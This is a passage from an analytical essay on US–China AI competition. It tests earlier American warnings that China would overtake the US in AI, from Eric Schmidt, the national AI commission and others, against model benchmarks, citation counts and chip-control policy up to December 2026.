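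Chips were the opposite case. China's chip industry was only about a ninth the size of America's in 2017, and the author explained that a chip company cannot get ahead through adoption alone. The author predicted that China would be first to use self-driving cars and AI medical diagnosis on a large scale, and thought this might eventually improve the underlying technology too. But the overall verdict on China's AI plans was "too soon to say", because most advanced research was still happening in the West and many centrally planned projects had "failed spectacularly".

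EPIC gave a harsher impression of the slides. It highlighted the phrase "Mass surveillance is a killer application" and said the presentation described the "draconian" consequences of Chinese AI. The first phrase is in the slides, but as a remark about which customers were paying Chinese AI companies. The word "draconian" appears in a question about the possible future of China's social credit system, a set of schemes for rating people's trustworthiness. The author thought Western reports had exaggerated that system, and called the local trials "inconsequential".

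The slides are good evidence that the commission stated its real opinion in public. Its members heard in private that America led in invention, China led in adoption and the outcome was uncertain. Six months later, they published much the same judgment in the interim report.

### The case for taking the commission at its word

The chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees each chose one commissioner, so neither party controlled the commission's membership. Congress also required the commission to publish its reports, and the commissioners released a draft of the final one for comment. The final report ran to 752 pages and included a chapter which said that the leading indexes put America ahead. Lobbyists who want to mislead people do not usually give them so much to check, or include evidence against their own case. At the meeting where the commission approved the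 report, Schmidt said that "we are ahead but that they are catching up".

The proposals also depended less on China than the rhetoric did. In MacroPolo's *American Leadership on AI Requires a Partisan Cease Fire* (2021), Matt Sheehan counted nearly 700 uses of "China" or "Chinese" in the final report, but found that its core recommendations were about America: reorganizing the government, funding research and chip factories, and admitting more skilled immigrants. Most of these could be sensible policies even if China made no further progress. Sheehan also pointed out that the chip money, $35 billion over five years, was 1.8 percent of the cost of the pandemic relief package Congress had just passed.

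That helps explain why the commissioners mentioned China so often. Sheehan noted that competition with a foreign adversary had been a uniting force in American politics, and he expected spending and immigration to divide the parties. Someone who wanted more research money for ordinary economic reasons would have had good reason to talk about China. This does not make the commissioners dishonest, but how often they mentioned China is a poor guide to how dangerous they thought it was.

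Agreement between Democrats and Republicans shows that the warning was not a partisan invention. It is much weaker evidence that the warning was correct, because politicians from both parties were reading the same few forecasts.

### Threat inflation and the missile gap

Political scientists call it threat inflation when someone describes a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Chaim Kaufmann, who studied the arguments for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, counted a claim as inflated if it went beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. His test does not depend on the speaker's motives or on how things turned out, which is useful because a person with a financial interest can still describe a threat accurately and a forecast can be wrong without being inflated.

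The classic American example is the missile gap. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many officials and politicians believed the Soviets would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles in place, fewer than the United States had.

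This partly resembles the AI warnings. In both cases, people projected a rival's rapid growth several years ahead, and some of them belonged to institutions that would get more money if others believed them. But the strongest AI warnings did not come from those who asked for the most money. The commission wanted tens of billions of dollars and gave one of the more careful forecasts. Chaillan, who said the contest was over, had just left the government and was not requesting a budget. Financial interest is therefore a poor explanation for why some warnings were so much stronger than others.

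Kaufmann's test also gives different results for different warnings. In 2019, Jeffrey Ding thought China was not about to overtake the United States, while Cady and Etzioni projected that it would soon lead in highly cited papers. The commission's warning of a "reasonable chance" within a decade falls between these views, so it was not inflated by this standard. Allison and Schmidt's description of China as a "full-spectrum" peer probably was inflated, because their own essay put China behind in chips and breakthrough research, and Chaillan's claim that it was "already over" clearly was.

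The missile gap was also much easier to disprove. Once the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from space, analysts could count its missiles. In 2021, there was no agreed way to measure countries' progress in AI, so someone who exaggerated China's position ran little risk of being proved wrong.

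## How the warnings looked after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 21 months after the AI commission approved its final report. No Chinese company had a comparable public chatbot. Baidu presented its competitor, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, but showed only prerecorded examples. People who later got access found that it made mistakes in basic arithmetic and translation.

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a Foreign Affairs article, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) treated Ernie Bot as typical. Chinese researchers had told them that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones, and they themselves put the gap at "years, not months". The researchers were anonymous, which makes their estimate hard to verify, but the article also included evidence that others could check. Chinese laboratories mostly reproduced and adjusted research from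 abroad, and in 2022 a Google researcher found that a long survey of the field from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had copied large sections from foreign papers. A European Union report of April 2023, cited by Brookings, found that American developers accounted for 73 percent of large language models and Chinese developers for 15 percent. Those figures did not measure the models' quality, but they were consistent with the gap that users could see for themselves.

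ChatGPT surprised Schmidt too. In early 2023 he called it a "watershed moment" and said "I didn't believe this a year ago" (Fox Business, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls ChatGPT 'watershed moment' for AI*). About a year earlier, in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022), he had repeated the commission's view that China was a peer in some areas and could pass the United States within a decade. His discussion of commercial competition in that paper focused on network platforms, which are services such as social networks that become more valuable as more people join.

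### What the release contradicted

Chaillan's claim held up worst. He had called the contest "already over" 13 months before ChatGPT, and even in his correction he insisted that China was ahead at that moment. China was well behind in large language models, which were about to become the center of the field.

Allison and Schmidt's phrase "full-spectrum peer" also looked wrong, although their exception for breakthroughs had allowed for something like ChatGPT. So did Schmidt's forecast in November 2017 that the two countries would "possibly" be level in five years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when those five years ended. Schmidt had hedged and was talking about AI as a whole, but China was nowhere near level in language models.

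ChatGPT's release did not disprove the AI commission's forecast, which ran to about 2031 and started from an American lead. It should still have made the forecast look somewhat less likely. The commissioners had written that the gap was closing quickly, but Schmidt's estimate of the American lead grew from one or two years in February 2021 to two to three years in 2023.

In March 2021, Robert Work warned that China would overtake the United States technologically within a decade unless the Pentagon took steps such as setting clear goals for digital readiness that year, USNI News reported. That condition did not fit OpenAI, a private company that got its computing power from Microsoft and whose lead did not depend on how the Pentagon wrote its requirements. The condition makes much more sense for military technology, but ChatGPT was not a test of that, or of face recognition, mobile payments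 or drones.

### The six elements and language models

Robert Work had judged that the United States led in talent, hardware and algorithms, and that China led in data, applications and integration. The three areas where he put the United States ahead mattered more for language models in 2022.

Hardware probably mattered most. Toner and colleagues found 17 Chinese language models developed with NVIDIA chips and only three developed with Chinese chips, one of which was Huawei's undertrained PanGu-Alpha. Chinese companies could still buy or rent good American chips at the time, so the shortage was not yet severe. They mostly had less computing power in one place, and less reason to commit it all to a single model before OpenAI had shown that this would work.

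Talent mattered too, but counts of graduates were a poor measure of it, since OpenAI had only a few hundred employees. The role of algorithms is harder to judge. Google researchers had published the basic design of these models, the transformer, in 2017 and anyone could use it, but OpenAI had experience in making such models very large and training them on people's ratings of their answers. Much of that knowledge was in the heads of its staff, so talent and algorithms are hard to separate here.

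Data did matter, but the useful kind was text. Allison and Schmidt had called China the "Saudi Arabia" of data. In October 2023, at a Harvard event with Allison, Schmidt said that Chinese developers were struggling to find enough text in Chinese, according to The Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023). In a discussion of open-source AI, he also told the students that "data is not your problem" and that talent and algorithms were, which is nearly the opposite of what the 2020 essay argued.

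He may have overcorrected. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newer text cut the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while the newer recipes cut it by a factor of only 3.7. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, and they measured success mostly with fairly easy multiple-choice questions, so the ratio could be quite different for a frontier model. Better text here, though, means text that someone has collected widely and filtered well. Allison and Schmidt deserve some credit for writing "quantity of *quality* data", but their evidence was about payment records and willingness to share personal information.

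ChatGPT was an application. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022, and the chat window did much to make it famous. An American company had therefore beaten every Chinese one in applications, an element where Work thought China was strong. But ChatGPT was one product, and its success doesn't negate what Chinese companies had achieved in payments or shopping.

ChatGPT required little integration because people used it in a browser, without connecting it to old equipment or command systems. An army that wanted to use a language model would face the same integration difficulties that the commission described in 2021, and ChatGPT's release did not show which country would handle them better.

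### Brain power and computing power

Allison and Schmidt had also written that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power". This looked plainly wrong after ChatGPT, as companies spent billions of dollars on chips, but more recent evidence is more favorable to the claim.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is the best recent source, because Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and can see figures that outsiders have to guess. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, quoted his remark that many had used "considerably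 less". Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the same forum, similarly concludes that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60 to 80 percent of all progress in AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, is the standard example of ingenuity making up for hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 with that of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta. DeepSeek used 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips.

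Allison and Schmidt were only partly right. A ceiling of 10²⁶ calculations is still about 300 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms, since they have to try many ideas before one works. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Epoch AI noted that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at large scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power it had taken to develop each of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the innovations that needed a lot of computing power, the requirement doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless doubted that a cap on computing power alone would do much to slow innovation.

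The biggest cause of progress in AI need not be the biggest cause of one country's lead over another. A published algorithm helps engineers in both countries, but a data center helps only those with access to it. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, wrote in Foreign Affairs that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Brain power may well have done more than chips to improve AI since 2022, while chips did more to keep the United States ahead.

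### The defense that the warnings were about adoption and the 2030s

A defender of the warnings can argue that ChatGPT is irrelevant because the warnings were about who would put AI to use, and about a date that had not yet arrived.

The essay gives this some support. In the Belfer Center version, Allison and Schmidt said they wanted to sound an alarm over China overtaking the United States "in applying AI in the decade ahead", which is a claim about adoption up to about 2030. In his House testimony of January 2020, Schmidt also allowed that China might not overtake the United States until 2030.

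But the defense that the warnings were only about adoption doesn't fit everything they wrote. The commission gave China a reasonable chance of becoming the leading center of AI innovation. Allison and Schmidt's essay used citation counts as evidence, as Schmidt also did in Congress, and those counts would be irrelevant to a warning only about adoption.

It is also not clear that China was good at adoption. Ding argued in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that it was not. He found that Chinese businesses had been slow to take up earlier information technologies, and he also pointed to regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers. Chinese consumers had adopted payment apps extremely fast, and American observers who saw this in shops could easily have assumed that factories and offices were adopting technology just as quickly.

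The defense looks better in 2026 than in 2023. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap open-weight models through industry instead of concentrating on the frontier. Beijing wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague, and like the 2017 plan, they show what Beijing intends. Rhodium Group attributes the strategy largely to American chip controls. Allison and Schmidt thought China would lead in adoption because it had more data and fewer scruples about privacy. If Rhodium Group is right, their prediction may come true partly because Chinese companies could not get enough chips to compete at the frontier and concentrated on adoption instead.

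### How Schmidt revised his estimates

After ChatGPT, Schmidt gave more public estimates of the gap than anyone else who had issued the warnings, and his estimates changed considerably.

In late March 2023, some technology leaders called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Schmidt opposed it in April because it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). Later that year, after his first visit to China in three years, he told TIME that the Chinese were two to three years behind and would catch up "if we stop running". The two statements do not fit together very well, because a six-month pause would have used up at most a quarter of the lead he described.

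At Harvard that October he said that China had been "late to the party" and was "a couple years behind", but then predicted that "they're going to win". The Harvard Gazette reported no date or condition for this forecast, which makes it more absolute than anything he had told Congress. He also gave a larger estimate of the American lead than he had in 2021.

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt sounded confident again. He told Bloomberg that the United States was "way ahead", probably by two or three years, "which in my world is an eternity", and that he expected the lead to last for a while (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*). Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* listed chip shortages and sanctions among China's difficulties and reported his warning that premature regulation could hurt American companies.

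Six months later, in another Bloomberg interview, apparently from November 2024, Schmidt withdrew his estimate that China was two to two and a half years behind, saying "I'm now wrong". He said Chinese companies had just released language models that rivaled the best American ones, "which I never thought would be possible". In CEOInterviews' transcript, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he named Alibaba's Qwen and a model spelled "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan, and judged that China had caught up or was very close behind.

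The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported a stronger version on 19 November, after Schmidt had again appeared with Allison, saying that the United States was "falling behind" and referring to China's "newfound lead". Its quotations from Schmidt do not go that far. He said that the Chinese seemed to have assembled enough chips "to pull it off", and he told Allison that the next edition of his book would need a chapter on "how we screwed up in this area". Both remarks are consistent with what he told Bloomberg, that China had roughly caught up.

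Chinese companies would have had to make two and a half to three and a half years of progress in six months to go from two or three years behind in May to level in November. A sudden jump is possible, but it is more likely that the May estimate was too high, the November one too low, or both. Schmidt was well connected and had recently been to China. If he could be wrong by a year or more in 2024, when anyone could test Chinese and American models side by side, his 2021 estimate of one or two years can't have been very precise either.

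He renewed the warning in 2025 with more emphasis on use, repeating the 2020 argument about adoption but leaving out the part about data. In May he and his colleague Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that China was at parity or pulling ahead in several technologies, including AI, and that it had a real edge in bringing technology to market. In August they argued in the same newspaper that Silicon Valley was too focused on pursuing superhuman AI, while China was putting existing AI to use.

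The critics also proved partly wrong. Toner and colleagues had written in June 2023 that Americans "should not be haunted" by the prospect of an imminent Chinese surge in language models. In January 2025, American Affairs recalled, DeepSeek's latest release took much of Washington by surprise. Toner and colleagues had judged the situation in 2023 soundly and had allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", but they overestimated how much the obstacles would matter.

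Censorship was one of those obstacles. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese language models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Strict new rules also required companies to "dispel rumors" spread with their software. These rules were good evidence against Schmidt's remark in 2021 that China was not stopping things because of regulation. But Chinese developers found ways to work despite them.

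Like Schmidt, Toner and her colleagues were arguing for a policy. They wanted Congress to regulate AI companies and thought fear of China was getting in the way. They compared that fear to the "bomber gap", another exaggerated Soviet threat of the 1950s. Two months earlier, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, had made a similar complaint about talk of an "AI race". Toner's article asked for stricter rules for companies like OpenAI, although she was on OpenAI's board at the time and so might have had a reason to play down its rivals.

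### Whether the warnings prevented what they predicted

China may have been behind in 2022 because the US government had acted on the warnings. A warning that works can seem mistaken afterward, and all the conditional forecasts were consistent with this possibility.

The two most important American measures, the CHIPS and Science Act and the export controls of October 2022, came too late to cause the lead that ChatGPT revealed. OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT early in 2022, and finished training GPT-4, the much better model it released in March 2023, in August 2022. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which paid for new American chip factories, on 9 August 2022, but chip factories take years to build. The Commerce Department announced its controls on exporting advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT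 came out. That was too late to slow the work that Chinese laboratories would have needed to do in 2021 to keep up.

Earlier measures are a slightly more plausible explanation. Huawei lost its Taiwanese chip supplier in 2020, which must have made it harder for the company to follow up PanGu-Alpha. But the American rules that caused the loss were mainly about Huawei's telecom equipment and its links to the Chinese state, and they did not affect most other Chinese AI developers. Warnings about China might also have encouraged American companies to invest, but Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, before the commission had published anything, and had ample commercial reasons for the investment.

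The US lead in late 2022 is therefore a fairly clean test of the warnings. The trends that worried Schmidt had continued for several years without much interference from Washington, and China had still not caught up in language models.

Congress and the administration acted on some of the commission's advice, but many of the measures came too late to affect ChatGPT, and some were never carried out.

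| What the commission wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| About $35 billion for chip factories | The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in August 2022 |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment, with allies | Washington acted in October 2022; Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 |
| National computing resource for researchers | Congress asked for a plan in a law of 2020; a pilot opened in January 2024 |
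| JAIC to report to the deputy secretary of defense | The Pentagon made the change by 2021 |
| $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense by 2026 | Congress never came close |
| National Technology Foundation | Congress did not create it; the National Science Foundation got a technology directorate instead |
| Technology council led by the vice president | No administration set it up |
| Digital Service Academy | Congress did not create it |
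| Easier immigration for skilled people | Congress passed no major reform |

Air & Space Forces Magazine confirmed the change at the JAIC in 2021. According to Breaking Defense, Groen estimated that year that about half of the final recommendations concerned defense and said the Pentagon was "already working on two-thirds of them", though it had not necessarily carried them out. On immigration, Schmidt was still complaining to TIME in 2023 that America educated the world's smartest people and then threw them out, which he called the stupidest thing the country did.

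The commission was not solely responsible for the measures that passed. Congress had authorized the chip program in January 2021, two months before the final report, and a worldwide chip shortage during the pandemic then gave carmakers and their workers a reason to support it. The CHIPS and Science Act also authorized large increases in science funding, but Congress later appropriated much less.

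The measures Washington adopted were mostly about chips, while those it left out were mostly about research funding and people, on which the commission had based much of its case. The United States led in language models in 2022 without the omitted measures. Private investors had supplied the money, and OpenAI and Google had hired from around the world under the immigration rules the commission wanted to change.

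The warnings may have influenced US policy after 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Schmidt and the Special Competitive Studies Project, the nonprofit that continued the commission's work, among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's strategy of using chips to slow China down. It also names CSET, the Georgetown center where Toner worked, so people could support this strategy without thinking China was winning.

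In October 2023 Schmidt said the controls were the reason that Chinese companies were "having trouble keeping up". By November 2024 he was saying that limiting hardware "worked for a while". Rhodium Group judged in 2026 that the controls still held China's total AI computing power far below America's, and that leading Chinese developers repeatedly named computing power as a core constraint. Some developers got around the constraint by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad, or training their models on the output of American ones.

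The controls probably helped preserve the American lead, though it is hard to say how much. Without them, Chinese companies would have had more NVIDIA chips, though still less money to spend on them than Microsoft or Google. They would also have had less reason to use chips efficiently, and Beijing would have had less reason to speed up the development of its own chip industry. The controls also make the original forecasts harder to judge. The commission had said that China could pass the United States "if current trends do not change", and from October 2022 the US government was deliberately changing one of those trends.

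## The dated forecasts compared with the position in December 2026

Some of the dates in the warnings have passed, while others run to 2030 or later. A strict reader and a generous one could score the same forecast differently, so it is better to set the rules before looking at the results:

- A forecast is true if the event happened by the last date given, and false if that date passed without it.
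- A forecast is not yet due if the event has not happened but there is still time. Schmidt's "five to ten years" from January 2020 runs to January 2030, so China's failure to overtake the United States by December 2026 does not refute it.
- A forecast is untestable if nobody measures what it predicted, or if its wording fits every outcome. "China could surpass the United States" would still be defensible if China never did.

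Most of the conditional forecasts applied only if current trends continued, and the American chip controls of October 2022 changed one of those trends. If China overtakes the United States anyway, the forecast was right. If China stays behind, the forecast can't be judged, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. It should not count as a success, since a forecaster could then add "if current trends do not change" to any prediction and never be wrong.

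The verdicts below also depend on how a lead in AI is measured. When a forecaster named a measure, such as cited papers, the verdict is based on it. When a forecaster said only "AI", the verdict is based on which country had the most capable general-purpose model available to the public. This measure favors the United States. By total citations or patents, Schmidt's date of 2025 would probably be correct.

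| Forecast | Last date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China catches up by 2020 (Schmidt in 2017, paraphrasing Beijing) | End of 2020 | False |
| China is "better than us" by 2025 (Schmidt in 2017, paraphrasing Beijing) | End of 2025 | False |
| China leads in the most-cited 1 percent of AI papers (Allen Institute) | End of 2025 | Untestable with the published counts, but plausible |
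| The US military is AI-ready by 2025 (the commission's target) | End of 2025 | Partly met |
| China overtakes in five to ten years on current trends (Schmidt in 2020) | January 2030 | Not yet due; condition changed |
| China outspends the United States on research of all kinds (Schmidt, citing others) | 2030 | Not yet due |
| China is able to pass the United States in the next decade if trends do not change (the commission) | March 2031 | Not yet due; condition changed |
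| The US armed forces lose their technical advantage unless they adopt AI faster (the commission) | March 2031 | Not yet due, and hard to test even then |
| The United States has no fighting chance in 15 to 20 years (Chaillan) | 2041 | Not yet due |

### Schmidt's 2017 dates and DeepSeek

In 2020 no Chinese language model came close to GPT-3, and at the end of 2025 the best model was still American. Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

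Beijing's target for 2025 was to lead in some technologies, a milder goal than the one Schmidt described, and China probably met it. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It lagged behind the leading American models, but CAISI noted that more and more Chinese companies were working at the world frontier of open-weight models.

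China came closest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. According to Stanford HAI (2026), R1 briefly matched the top American model that February. On Epoch AI's index it scored 139.3, while OpenAI's o1, released the month before, scored 142.7. Converting that gap into months is harder than it looks:

- R1 came out about one month after o1, which was still slightly better.
- It came out about four months after o1-mini, the last American record holder that it beat.
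- Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 3.3 points is just under three months.

The same release put China one, three or four months behind, depending on the method used. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes the three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the last, because companies release models at irregular intervals and no two models score exactly the same.

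R1 also bears on a forecast by Allison and Schmidt. Allison wrote in December 2019 that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pass it. R1 arrived five years and one month later, so the first half of the forecast was very close, but the second half was wrong. In October 2026 Schmidt's nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which charts the gap on Epoch AI's index. It shows the American lead falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025.

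### How far behind China was in 2026

The gap narrowed again in 2026, partly because Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. SCSP scored Kimi K3 at 158 on the index, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The next day, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that Kimi had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking of text models and cost 40 percent less. But Fable 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's best model in June.

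Other estimates cover different models and tests. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, which studied leading Chinese open-weight models, had put them six to ten months behind for most of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, had found an average gap of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily reported a smaller gap in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

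Two more estimates use the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models: Cross's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (2026) and the latest estimate, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Fortune (2026) gave figures from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

| Date | Comparison | How far China was behind | Source |
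|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Users' votes on Arena | 39 points | Fortune |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence's measure | 6 percent, down from 9 in May | ChinaTechNews |
| 2026 | Open-weight Chinese models and the US frontier | 4 to 7 months | NDTV |
| September 2026 | Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 | 3 index points | Cross |
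| October 2026 | Top models of each country | About 3 percent | China Daily |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the top closed models | 11 to 12 index points | EconoTimes |

Fortune's figure of 2.7 percent for the 39-point lead on Arena means very little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. The usual formula for such ratings converts a lead of *d* points into the probability that users prefer the stronger model, which is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 39 points gives 56 percent, while the American lead of more than 300 points in May 2023 gives about 85 percent. An ordinary user would therefore have noticed the difference easily in 2023 but might well have missed it in 2026.

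The nearly level ratings from Arena's users do not show that the two countries' models were almost equally capable. Many questions are easy enough for both, and users then mostly choose between writing styles. Harder tests separate the models better, which may explain why CAISI found an eight-month lag just after the Arena ratings.

The gap widened from 3 points in September to 11 in the newest figure, from 4 December, though the two may not be on the same scale because Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index. The pattern still resembles what happened after R1, when a strong Chinese release brought China close to the frontier and the next American releases widened the gap again. Judging the competition on the day of a big Chinese release therefore makes it seem closer to over than it is.

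Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Since Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, this is also a fair estimate of China's lag. The estimates in months put China four to eight months behind for most of 2026. They compare only released models, so they exclude any that developers in either country were keeping private.

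### Whether China could still overtake by 2030 or 2031

If China was six months behind in December 2026, it would have to make 43 months of progress in 37 months to catch up by January 2030, the end of Schmidt's range. That means progressing about 16 percent faster than the United States. To catch up by March 2031, when the commission's decade ends, it would have to progress about 12 percent faster. Neither rate is outlandish, but China would have to sustain it for years, and the gap has widened and narrowed since January 2025 without steadily shrinking.

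One of the trends behind Schmidt's forecast has not continued. The Global AI Index, from which he took his range, had reported very fast growth in Chinese contributions to AI projects on GitHub. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), China's share of the more visible AI projects on GitHub has leveled off since 2019. In 2025 it was 11 percent, compared with 32 percent for the United States. The two measures differ, and the comparison understates Chinese activity because many Chinese programmers use domestic sites such as Gitee. Even so, the leveling off shows why forecasters should not extrapolate a growth rate from a very low starting point.

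Some of the commission's "current trends" shifted in favor of the United States and others against it. Chip controls hindered China, and Washington was still tightening them in late 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expected to need 12 or more if it lost all access to computers abroad. The commission's fears about talent came true. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. The country still had more of them than any other, so its advantage had not disappeared.

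If China is still behind in 2031, the commission's forecast will lapse. Its summary said only that China had the ability to surpass the United States, which would be hard to refute even then. Its claim that China had a "reasonable chance" of doing so is more useful. A single outcome cannot prove a probability wrong, but the estimate looks quite sensible given that China is a few months behind more than halfway through the decade, despite the chip controls.

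Whether China can take the lead depends partly on how it stayed so close. SCSP reports that Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, which allegedly used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. The suspected purpose was distillation, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one. These are a competitor's allegations, and SCSP accepts that test scores cannot distinguish distillation from real Chinese engineering gains. But if distillation did account for much of China's progress, it would help China stay close and do much less to help it take the lead, because distillation requires a stronger model that already exists.

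China may also do better than its best model suggests. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. A setback at one Chinese developer therefore matters less than one at any of the three American leaders. But splitting scarce chips among dozens of companies makes it harder for any of them to train the largest model.

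JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (May 2026) assessed the whole competition, including energy, finance and policy. It concluded that the United States had a "meaningful overall lead" that was narrower and more fragile than most people thought. It found that hardware was the clearest American advantage and that China had a growing advantage in energy. Robert Work's warning about Taiwan had no date, but it still applies because one Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip.

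### Cited papers and research spending

The Allen Institute predicted in 2019 that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 1 percent of AI papers in 2025. Stanford HAI's newest figures do not cover that group, but they cover a broader one and a narrower one. Across all AI papers, China had 20.6 percent of citations in 2024 and the United States had 12.6 percent. Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, China's count rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

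The top 100 papers are about 0.04 percent of the 258,000 or so AI publications that Stanford HAI counted in 2024, whereas the top 1 percent would contain roughly 2,600 papers. China's 41 papers in the top 100 do not show whether it leads the United States in this smaller group. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both, and the United States once had 64 of the 100, according to Business Today (2026). For China to be ahead with 41, the American number would have had to fall by at least 24.

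A Chinese lead in the top 1 percent by 2025 is therefore plausible, but nobody has published the count that would confirm or refute it. Papers from 2025 also need a few more years to collect citations. The database covers only publications in English and does not identify a country for 39 percent of the papers from 2024.

The same figures give a rough idea of quality. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers (17.8 percent for China and 7.3 percent for the United States) suggests that the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. In the figures for 2016 that Jeffrey Ding gave to Congress, it received more than twice as many. The sources differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but it agrees with the officials' view that Chinese research was improving in quality as well as growing in volume.

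Despite those gains, China has not built the best models. Stanford HAI's full report lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, while its website lists 59 and 35. Both counts come from a database that keeps growing, and both give a ratio of about five to three. In 2019 many people treated highly cited papers as an early sign of who would build the best AI. China has since passed the United States in total citations, but American companies have still built every record-setting model.

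Schmidt's forecast that China would pass the United States in total research spending by 2030 still has time to come true. The result may depend on the exchange rate used, because the same number of yuan pays for more researchers in China than in the United States. A comparison that adjusts for prices will show China overtaking earlier than one at market rates. Schmidt did not specify which he meant, so if the totals are close, his forecast could be right by one measure and wrong by the other.

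### Adoption

Forecasts about adoption are harder to judge than forecasts about models because no single score measures adoption. DW reported that Chinese companies have widely deployed open-weight models in business, government services and consumer devices. Factories in China also install more industrial robots than those in any other country. This fits Allison and Schmidt's prediction that China would be strong in applying AI. But "widely" doesn't specify how much the models are used, and many industrial robots repeat fixed movements with little or no AI.

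American companies were spending far more. JPMorganChase estimated that they put $490 billion into AI in 2025, but it had not yet found economy-wide productivity gains that would justify the spending. The estimate also measures an input rather than results, as did the research budgets that officials cited in 2019.

Open-weight models also make it harder to compare the two countries' adoption of AI. Rhodium Group found that the high prices of frontier models were pushing even American companies to use cheap open-weight models for routine work. When an American insurer runs a Chinese model on its own computers, both countries could count it as a success, because the United States is adopting AI and China is gaining influence. On this evidence, neither country clearly leads in adoption, though China clearly leads in supplying models that anyone can download and run.

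### The armed forces

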